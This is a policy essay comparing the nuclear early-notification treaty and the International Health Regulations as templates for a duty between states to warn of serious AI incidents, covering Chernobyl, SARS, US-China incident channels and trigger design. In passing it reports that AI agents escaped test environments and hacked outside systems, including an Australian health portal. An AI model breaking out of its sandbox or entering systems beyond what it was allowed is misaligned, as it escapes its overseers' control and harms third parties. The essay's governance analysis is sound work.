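# Early warning between states about serious AI incidents: what the nuclear and health treaties offer as models

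## What a duty to warn other states is, and where the two models came from

A duty of notification is an obligation in international law: a state that learns of a dangerous event on its territory, or in an activity under its control, must warn any other states the event could harm, either directly or through an international body that passes the warning on. The warning gives those states time to protect people. The state where the event happens usually knows of it first, and people elsewhere cannot see the danger until it reaches them, when the cheapest protective steps may no longer help. With a warning, a neighbouring country can keep its dairy cows off contaminated grass, or a hospital abroad can isolate a traveller with an unexplained fever.

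Most states have accepted two duties of this kind. The Early Notification Convention of 1986 covers nuclear accidents, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives and relays the warnings. The International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO), cover outbreaks and other health events that may cross borders. The current version dates from 2005 and was amended in 2024. Both treaties took their present form after a government withheld information about a danger from other states. They are the obvious models for a similar duty to warn of serious AI incidents, such as an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it.

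### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On Sunday the first contaminated air reached Sweden and readings at some of the country's automatic measuring stations began to rise, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The institute did not start collecting those readings systematically until Monday.

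By then the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, had raised the alarm. An employee's shoes had set off a radiation monitor there on the morning of Monday 28 April. Kyiv Post puts this at half past seven, and Time magazine puts the first signs at nine. Time zones may explain part of the gap, because *Accident and immediate consequences*, by the campaign group WISE International, also gives nine o'clock, but in Chernobyl time, two hours ahead of Sweden. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent about 800 people away from the site.

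The radiation protection institute heard the news at about 10 a.m., and its emergency group met half an hour later. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast had abnormal readings too, as did Finland and Denmark. At 12.15 Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters for detecting nuclear weapons tests, learned of it. Its staff analysed the latest Stockholm sample and found radioactive substances in proportions that pointed to a reactor accident. That morning's wind calculations showed that the air had passed over the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had five possible sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl.

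Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and Time reported that Soviet officials maintained for six hours that nothing had happened. At 9 p.m. a Moscow newsreader read out a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, measures were under way, the people affected were receiving help, and a government commission had been set up. The statement did not give the time of the accident or mention radioactivity. It came more than two and a half days after the explosion and a day after the radioactive cloud had reached Sweden.

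The Soviet silence probably did Sweden little harm. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection never thought iodine tablets necessary and saw little need for measures against the cloud itself. It kept the radioactive iodine in dairy milk well below its limit by keeping cows indoors where the grass was too contaminated. A Soviet warning on the Saturday would have given it roughly a day's start. But Sweden was unusually well equipped. It had 25 permanent measuring stations left over from the years of atmospheric weapons tests, and filters that could be used to tell whether radioactive material came from a reactor or a bomb. Few governments had that much expertise of their own. In a 1982 IAEA questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries answered that they might not be ready to deal with a major radiation accident alone, the US audit office GAO reported in 1985.

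The IAEA had already published guidance for such a case in January 1985, in its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), drawn up by experts from 19 states, including the Soviet Union. The guidelines advised neighbouring states to agree in advance on which events to report, to name contact points staffed around the clock, and to test the lines often. States "may wish to consider" such arrangements, but they had no obligation to make them. The guidelines were also designed for short distances. Their practical rule called for immediate notification where a plant's emergency planning zone, the area around it for which the authorities prepare protective measures in advance, crossed a border. Forsmark is roughly a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl, far outside any such zone.

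Some pairs of governments had gone further. An article in the IAEA's bulletin (1986) mentions many agreements between European neighbours on early notification and mutual help. France's agreements with Switzerland (1979) and West Germany (1981) covered any event with possible radiological effects across the border, though they exempted military secrets. But states had no general obligation to warn each other.

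On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's governing board met in special session and asked the Director General to convene government experts to draft two international agreements urgently, one on notification and one on assistance. The experts were to take the existing guidelines into account. Those guidelines had proposed that states report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law text) uses the same phrase. The agency's General Conference adopted the Convention on 26 September, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

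Five months is very fast for a treaty. The Option Space, a newsletter that compared Chernobyl with other crises to see when a disaster produces an international agreement, attributes the speed to conditions that were mostly in place beforehand: a trusted institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, governments with aligned interests, and a solution ready for use. Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, harmed no other country and led to no treaty. Fukushima in 2011 received the same top grade on the accident scale as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The comparison rests on a handful of well-known cases, so these conditions are plausible rather than established. The borrowed phrase in Article 1 does support the claim that a solution was ready.

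### SARS and the health regulations

In health, by contrast, a binding duty to notify was already decades old when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread in 2003. But until their 2005 revision, the International Health Regulations (IHR) required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so the duty did not cover SARS, a new disease.

The first known case of SARS occurred on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in the Chinese province of Guangdong, according to the timeline in WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). China's health ministry told WHO of the outbreak twelve weeks later, on 11 February 2003, when it counted 305 cases and five deaths. On 14 February, WHO heard that the outbreak was coming under control, according to its *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). A physician who had treated patients in Guangdong then travelled to Hong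 Kong with symptoms and stayed at a hotel. Investigators later traced the outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and Hong Kong to contact with him at the hotel.

The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and emergency travel recommendations on 15 March. The Chinese authorities did not release updated figures for Guangdong until late March. After consulting Chinese officials, WHO staff concluded from those figures that the earlier pneumonia cases had been SARS. By the end of the first week of May, 30 countries had reported more than 7,000 probable cases and more than 500 deaths. The WHO's director-general publicly accused a member state of putting the world at risk.

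Fidler points out in *China Confronts ‘New World Order’* that China nevertheless had no international legal obligation to report SARS to any state or organisation, because the only relevant rules did not list the disease. This is perhaps the most useful fact in the episode for someone drafting a duty today. China's duty in 2002 covered only three diseases, and the result was much the same as in 1986, when the Soviet Union had no general duty at all.

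SARS also produced unusually direct evidence of how much a warning can help. WHO reported that the largest outbreaks occurred in places that had cases before its travel recommendations of 15 March, and that afterwards every country with imported cases, excluding provinces in China, either stopped further transmission or kept the number of new cases very low. WHO was judging the effect of its own advice, and countries that SARS reached later also knew more about the disease. But they got that knowledge through the same alerts and reports, so it is hard to count it as a separate cause.

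The revision of the IHR began in 1995, eight years before the SARS epidemic gave it urgency. In a May 2003 report, the WHO called the outbreak "firm evidence of the need for such regulations", and the World Health Assembly, in which the member states vote, adopted the new text in May 2005. That text replaced the short list with a general description. States must now report "all events that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern", as the WHO's David Heymann put it, quoted in *WHO Proposes New Battle Plan Against Bird Flu* in Restaurant Business.

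### The two instruments in outline

The Convention applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety there. The state responsible for the facility or activity must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that the release may physically affect what happened, when and where. It can tell those states directly or through the agency. It must then give them any information it has that would help them limit the consequences, and answer their questions as far as is practicable. The IAEA immediately passes the notification to the treaty's parties, its own member states, other states at risk and relevant international organisations, and gives the further details to those that ask. Each party names a contact point, and these contact points and the IAEA's own must be available at all times.

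The IHR route every notification through the WHO. A state that detects an unusual health event assesses it with the decision instrument, a flowchart in Annex 2. If the answers point to a possible international emergency, the state's contact point, called a National Focal Point, notifies the WHO. The WHO assesses the event with that state and gives other states the information they need to protect themselves. Its Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern and, if so, issues recommendations on how countries should respond. The WHO can also consider reports from other sources and ask the state concerned to verify them. By contrast, no article of the nuclear treaty provides for the IAEA to step in if the state where the accident happened does not report it.

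### Notification, incident report, information sharing and response

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate several activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to separate three of them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). All three concern companies and their own authorities. Warnings between states are a fourth activity, which the table compares with the Forum's three.

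| | Who tells whom | When | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A state tells other states or an international body | As soon as an event meets the treaty's trigger, if possible before harm reaches them | Time for others to protect themselves |
| Incident report | Usually a company tells a public authority | After a qualifying incident, within a set period | Awareness and oversight |
| Information sharing | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Continuously | Learning and prevention |
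| Incident response | The company's own teams work with affected parties and outside help | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Containment and repair |

Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing in one country breaks into a hospital's computers in another. Shutting down the agent and closing the security hole is response. The company's account to its own government is an incident report. That government's warning to the hospital's government is a notification. If the company later explains to its competitors how the agent got out, that is information sharing. The steps depend on one another, since a government cannot pass on what no company has told it, but a law that requires one step does not ensure the others. In the nuclear field, states also covered notification and emergency assistance in separate documents, first in IAEA guidelines and then in the treaties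 of 1986.

The Frontier Model Forum defines an incident report as a "formal notification" to a government body. A treaty that borrowed language from both the Forum and the nuclear and health treaties could easily leave it unclear whether a company or a state owed the duty.

The Forum's advice should also be read with its membership in mind, since its members are companies that would have to file the reports. It recommends tight definitions and deadlines that leave room for thorough analysis, and it would generally leave near misses and other early signs to voluntary sharing. Some of this is sensible. Loose definitions can bury serious reports under trivial ones, and requiring a finished investigation by a short deadline will produce unreliable accounts. The Convention handles the second problem differently. It requires only the data "then available" to the notifying state, with updates to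 follow, so it can require a fast report before the facts are certain. It also applies when a release is only likely, so a duty modelled on it would begin earlier than the incident reporting the Forum describes.

### Why AI incidents invite the comparison

In 2026 AI agents began to break into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to enter. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists several cases: OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run, and an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian case most clearly crossed a border. It resembles Chernobyl in that the first people to understand what had happened were in another country, and the affected government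 depended on them to say so.

The attacks did far less harm than Chernobyl. Most of those reported, according to Fischer and Presta, did not expose personal data. Such attacks can also be harder to identify and trace. Sweden could identify a reactor accident from an air filter and trace it with a weather map, whereas the owner of a hacked system may notice an intrusion without knowing that an AI agent was behind it or whose agent it was.

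Existing law deals mainly with a company's report to an authority. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to that office. In the United States, some states have passed reporting laws, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Even a perfect report to the EU or California would not by itself have warned the Australian government.

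As of early December 2026, no multilateral treaty appears to oblige states to warn one another of an AI incident. On 9 November, France launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée. Its signatories support "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as quoted in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies among the first signatories; Global News also names Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text is voluntary, much as the IAEA's guidelines were in 1985. The United States and China agreed in September on their own channel for incidents, according to *Kako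 bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovene newspaper Delo.

A worse AI incident probably would not produce a warning treaty as quickly as Chernobyl did. *The Option Space* concludes that AI disasters may not readily lead to agreements, and recommends building the institutions and political readiness first. In 1986 the drafters already had the IAEA and a description of a reportable event that experts from East and West had worked on together. Governments still disagree about what makes AI dangerous, according to Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, and the sharpest differences are between rich and poor countries.

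## Choosing which states are bound, in what legal form and through which body

Governments that want a duty to warn of AI incidents could write a separate treaty, adopt regulations under an existing organisation, add a protocol to a broader convention, or settle for a voluntary hotline between two governments. Each form reaches a different set of states, so it helps to first identify which states would have warnings to send and which would need to receive them.

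### Which state owes the warning

The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A duty to notify that bound only those two states would cover most of the places where a very large system could go wrong, but the people at risk live in many more countries. An American company built the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal, and a promise between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. An AI treaty might therefore work with few notifying states, provided that many others could receive the warnings.

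Open models complicate the choice of which states to bind. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that once a developer publishes a model for download, users can modify and run it without the developer's knowledge or control. Almost all Chinese models are open in this sense. An incident could therefore begin in a country with no AI company. In that respect AI is closer to disease, which can break out anywhere, than to nuclear power.

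The two existing instruments also differ on which state must notify. Under the IHR, a state must notify when the event is in its territory. Under the Early Notification Convention, it must notify when the accident involves its own facilities and activities, or those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". Suppose a company in one country builds an agent, a laboratory in a second country tests it on servers in a third, and the agent breaks into a hospital in a fourth. A territorial rule might put the duty on the country with the servers, whose government may know nothing about the test. The nuclear wording could put the duty on each of the first three countries.

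Overlapping duties are probably better than gaps, since two warnings about one event do little harm and a gap means no warning at all. But if several governments share a duty, each may wait for another to act. To prevent this, a draft could make the developer's state responsible first and require any other state to notify if it has evidence of the incident and has seen no warning. The IHR similarly require a state that finds an imported case of a dangerous disease to tell the WHO, even though the outbreak began elsewhere.

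### A stand-alone treaty

The Early Notification Convention took effect quickly because Article 12 required the consent of only three states, and a state could consent by signature alone. The treaty opened for signature on 26 September 1986 and entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the Chernobyl explosion. A state that still had to ratify could declare that it would apply the treaty provisionally. This was useful because some of the most important members took longer to ratify. The Soviet Union did so in December 1986, China in September 1987 and the United States in September 1988. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties, so after forty years dozens of states have still not joined.

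By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests required 44 named states to ratify it before it could bind any state, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

If three states were enough to bring an AI notification treaty into force, the six governments that BetaKit counted among the first signatories of the Paris Call could have one in force within weeks of signing it. They could name contact points and practise using them. However, the treaty would not bind the United States and China, where most of the useful warnings would have to come from. The low threshold worked in 1986 because the large nuclear powers were going to join anyway.

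### Regulations that bind unless a state objects

The WHO's constitution gives the World Health Assembly an unusual power to adopt binding regulations on a few subjects, including the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set time. The current IHR took effect this way in June 2007 for nearly every country, far more than have ever joined the nuclear treaty.

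Amendments work the same way. The Assembly adopted a large set on 1 June 2024, and the WHO's formal notice in September gave most members until 19 July 2025 to object. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, and they took effect for most other members on 19 September 2025. By then the United States had also given notice that it would leave the WHO, but its departure took effect only on 22 January 2026. If it had not objected, the amendments would have bound it for at least the four months before it left.

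Lawyers can argue about whether the older IHR still bind the United States. The regulations are binding under the WHO's constitution, which a departing state no longer accepts, and a state outside the WHO becomes a party to the regulations only by accepting them itself.

Default consent evidently works well for governments that are indifferent or slow to act, as most are on most subjects, but it cannot hold a powerful state that wants to leave. It also puts the duty to notify at risk from any other dispute about the organisation. The United States' stated reasons for leaving the WHO included the organisation's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American contributions. The obligation to notify outbreaks was not among its main complaints, but was lost as a result of them. The United States remains a party to the nuclear convention, which a state can leave only by denouncing that treaty itself.

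A more basic obstacle is that no organisation has a power over AI like the one the WHO has over health, and states would have to ratify a treaty to create such an organisation. The method would therefore save time only from the second set of rules onward.

### A protocol to a framework convention

A framework convention sets out general aims and institutions and leaves specific obligations to later protocols, which states join separately. The standard example is the pair of treaties protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few firm duties, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on harmful chemicals. In 2024 researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed such a framework convention for global AI challenges. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature the same year. It deals with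 human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no alert system.

A framework convention would let governments sign the general part before they agree on which dangers matter, but it would also invite negotiation about everything. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A framework convention would therefore have to offer poorer states some help with capacity-building. That might be a fair exchange for their membership, but a warning duty would have to wait while negotiators agreed on what help to offer.

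The nuclear states adopted narrow treaties on notification and assistance in 1986, before the general Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. An AI notification treaty could likewise come before a general framework, with a clause that lets the later framework absorb it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are building something much lighter than any of these. Their officials had held one earlier meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and nothing lasting came of it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, this was because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, instead argues that the channel did not survive the change of president mainly because the people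 who ran it were generalists from diplomacy and the White House. Both explanations support sending people who understand the models and have the authority to speak.

President Trump and President Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue. According to Asia Society, the US government had still not issued a parallel statement two months later.

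The incident channel came out of trade talks. Teams led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The Chinese commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that the two sides agreed to set up the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations and held a first session. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

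On 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, most of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In its one sentence on the channel, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese announcement of 26 September, also covers the channel in one sentence, but refers to "AI-related incidents". The fact sheet claims that both leaders agreed to use the American term for "the applicable emerging technologies", but does not name those technologies. If anyone reads "super intelligence" as narrower than "artificial intelligence", the two governments will have promised to discuss different sets of events.

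China and the United States also disagree about whether the channel should lead to global governance. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance and said that the UN should have the central role. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

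In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

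The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, and the United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump told reporters that both men saw some minimal safeguards as a good thing. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when they asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written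 statement from the talks includes this.

At the start of December, the public record contains only the decision to have a channel and a few sentences about its purpose. Neither government appears to have published what would trigger a message, how soon it must be sent, which offices will send and receive messages, or when the line will open. Some of this may exist in unpublished texts. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

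### What IAPS proposes, and the record of the hotlines

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published the most detailed suggestions for filling these gaps. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published after the May summit by IAPS researchers Karson and Koh, recommends a voluntary channel only for urgent technical information about AI incidents. It would exclude accusations, intelligence, arguments over AI policy and slow-onset problems. They would keep it bilateral because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and every additional party brings its own agenda. Officials would use it for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that both sides knew how it worked.

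The proposal names the State Department as a possible lead host on the American side, since it already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced models, could provide technical support. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

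Karson and Koh call the messages in their proposed channel "notifications" because the channel would be voluntary and "reporting" sounds regulatory to them. The nuclear and health instruments, however, make notification a legal duty.

Their evidence for a new line is the poor record of the existing ones. The United States called on the Beijing-Washington hotline after its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001, but nobody answered either time. China left the separate Defense Telephone Link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Calls on that link also require 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow if an AI agent were already inside somebody's network.

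Karson and Koh conclude from this record that civilian agencies should run the channel, since military contacts are the first to suffer when relations worsen. The cases support this only in part. Calls in 1999 and 2001 went unanswered on a line that connected political leaders, so civilian control did not keep that line working. Karson and Koh also accept that political shocks can disrupt any channel between the two countries.

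The calls in 1999 and 2001 are also an imperfect comparison for a warning, because the caller mainly wanted to calm an angry government. A call about a runaway AI agent could carry technical details that the other side needs to stop it, which would be a better reason to answer. But nobody has tested whether Beijing or Washington would answer such a call in a crisis.

Another IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, gives the armed forces a larger part. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue modelled on the regular talks between the two countries' navies and air forces about safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee military and non-military subgroups that include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. The subgroups would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents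 afterwards. Godek and Elmgren reason that the two governments have sustained talks when these were regular, narrow and useful to both sides. This design is more elaborate, but the two governments would at least agree on what counts as an incident before either had to report one.

Trade negotiators are in charge of the actual channel, which follows neither plan. Asia Society notes that the US Treasury is not traditionally a major player in AI and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. The arrangement gives the channel a sponsor close to the president, but it also ties the channel to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, but the presidents still met and talked about AI. One meeting is weak evidence, but it is more encouraging than the hotlines'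 record.

### A binding duty, and the doubts about it

One argument for a binding multilateral duty is that a bilateral US-China channel leaves out almost every other country, including Australia, even though these countries use AI systems built by companies elsewhere. A voluntary channel also lets political leaders decide whether to warn other states when a warning would be most embarrassing. A legal duty to notify within a set time would give civil servants grounds to object when a minister wants to wait.

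Chernobyl is the best evidence on this point. Soviet experts had helped to write the IAEA's voluntary guidelines, and the Soviet government still told no one. (A binding duty is no guarantee either, and a badly drawn one can miss the event altogether, as the IHR's list of three diseases missed SARS.)

Many analysts think a treaty between the United States and China is out of reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. MacCarthy and Schonander want only regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happens. They do not propose aiming for shared norms.

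A duty to warn requires much less than arms control, though. It would not stop the United States or China from building or selling anything. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a binding duty of this kind in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and both joined the Early Notification Convention during the Cold War. The 1971 agreement also shows that a bilateral agreement can be legally binding, so the United States and China could make one without waiting for other countries.

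Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the United States and China can agree on, VOA reports. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Nothing that either government published after Shenzhen contradicts him. He still thinks talks could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence.

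Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has a more practical objection. He told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Then they would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and find technical staff for the work. This is the hardest objection to answer, and it applies to every legal form. The Soviet state owned the reactor at Chernobyl and knew about the explosion at once, whereas the American government does not own OpenAI's agents and may learn that one has escaped only when the company chooses to disclose it.

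Karson and Koh concede that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but would start on the channel anyway, because building it will take time and the risks are growing quickly. That seems right for a voluntary channel, since little is lost if nobody uses it. Having domestic reporting in place first matters more for a binding duty. A state that promises to notify others but learns of its own incidents from the press will soon be in breach, and other states will have trouble telling whether it didn't know about an incident or concealed it. A treaty could meet Triolo's objection by obliging each party to set up domestic reporting by a fixed date, before the duty to notify applies to it.

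### Where the warning should go

A receiving body must be able to respond at any hour, keep an up-to-date list of contact points, and have permission to pass warnings on without asking the sender's government again. The IAEA does this for nuclear accidents. The WHO also questions states about events they have not reported, which takes more expertise and authority. An AI body would need members on both sides of the US-China divide, or it would receive no warnings from one of the two main sources.

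| Candidate | In its favour | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Staff who test advanced models | China is not a member |
| OECD | A common format for describing AI incidents | China is not a member, and the OECD has no emergency role in AI |
| UN body | All states can take part | American opposition to global AI governance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese backing and 29 signatories | The United States is unlikely to send warnings there |
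| New agency | A mandate written for the task | Years of negotiation before the first warning |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024 to share research and testing methods, has the most relevant knowledge, but its member institutes are small and have little power. CAISI, the American member, cannot compel companies to do anything. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the office to pause publication of its evaluations. An alert desk needs more protection from politics than CAISI has had. The network could still advise another body on whether a reported event is technically plausible.

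The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has done the most work on describing incidents. It has published a common reporting framework, which Karson and Koh suggest as one basis for a US-China message template, and it runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Both were designed for learning and statistics, and news reports arrive too late to serve as warnings. Incident sharing was among the main AI topics at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. But the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's existing scheme under which companies report on their own practices.

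All 193 UN member states can take part in the Global Dialogue, but it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel that advises it has a three-year remit, and the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its evidence. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel is an operational body, so a UN alert office would need a new decision by member states. The United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI, would probably resist such an office. China would probably welcome it, but it is also building the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish that organization.

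A new agency could have the right members and powers from the start, if governments could agree on them. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents gave the task to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. AI has no equivalent agency, and a treaty that depended on creating one might not take effect for a long time.

The drafters could avoid the wait by making the receiving body optional at first. The Early Notification Convention already lets a state warn others directly or through the IAEA. An AI treaty could require direct warnings between contact points from the day it takes effect, and name a body to relay them once the parties agree on one. At first, it would need only a directory of contact points that someone keeps current. UN member states opened a directory of this kind in 2024 for security incidents in computer networks, so even governments that reject a UN role in governing AI might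 accept one for AI incidents. A state sending direct warnings could leave out countries it dislikes or forgets, so the treaty would have to require that a warning go to every party the incident could affect, and to all parties when the sender cannot tell which those are.

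## Defining which AI incidents must be reported

Every duty to notify needs a trigger, the condition that makes notification obligatory. The nuclear convention defines its trigger in one long sentence. The health treaty uses a short list of diseases and a set of questions for everything else. An AI treaty can borrow from both, but AI incidents are harder to recognise than a reactor fire or a case of smallpox. The laws that already define a serious AI incident also mostly apply only after somebody has been harmed.

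### The nuclear trigger

Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention (Centre for International Law text) applies to an accident that involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list, has released or is likely to release radioactive material, and has led or may lead to a cross-border release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list has six entries: any reactor "wherever located"; fuel-cycle plants; waste facilities; the transport and storage of fuel and waste; radioisotopes for medicine, industry, farming and research; and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. A government therefore knows in advance which of its sites could oblige it to warn other states.

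The Convention also covers possible releases, so a state with an overheating reactor may have to send a warning before anything has leaked. But it does not define "accident", which makes it less clear whether sabotage counts. The IHR avoid this problem because they cover unusual health events whatever their origin or source, as *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* notes. That wording is safer for AI, since investigators may need weeks to find out whether somebody misused an agent or it went wrong by itself.

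Article 1 sets no threshold for dose, quantity of material or casualties. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the trigger as a test of spread rather than severity, so a state need not give notice of an accident that is terrible at home but cannot affect anyone abroad. The treaty does not explain why it leaves numbers out, but some reasons are easy to guess. The instruments at a damaged plant may not work, and a numerical trigger would give its operators an excuse to wait for a reading. Neighbouring countries also differ in their distance from the plant and in what they grow, so one number might not suit them all. In 1986 there was also no agreed scale for rating nuclear accidents. The seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale came in 1990, but governments use it to inform the public, and the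 duty to notify still depends on the cross-border test.

A numerical threshold for reporting might even have excused the Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl. If the threshold had been the dose at which a neighbour needs iodine tablets, Moscow could have argued that it owed Sweden no warning, even though Sweden had to protect its milk from contamination.

The drawback is that the government that has the accident decides whether it is significant for other states, and it has good reasons to decide that it is not. Drafters can get some of the benefit of numerical thresholds by using them to define which activities the treaty covers, since this requires no measurement during an emergency. Under the EU's Seveso III directive on industrial accidents, a site's duties depend on how much of a dangerous substance it handles. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a "frontier" model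 partly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An AI treaty could cover the training, testing, storage and use of models above such a threshold and describe the reportable accident in words. The threshold would need regular revision, because models below it can also do serious damage.

The list in Article 1 does not include nuclear weapons. A submarine's reactor seems to be covered by the phrase "wherever located", but a warhead that burns or breaks open fits none of the six entries. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. Article 3 does not mention weapons, but it leaves each government to decide whether to warn others about accidents involving them.

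### The health trigger

The IHR define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. A national official has to judge whether an event might become one, and the decision instrument in Annex 2 divides that judgement into steps.

The official begins with the always-notify list. A single case of smallpox, polio from wild-type virus, influenza of a new subtype or SARS requires notification whatever the circumstances, according to *Global Public Health Security*. For most other events the official answers four questions:

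1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Two yes answers make notification obligatory.

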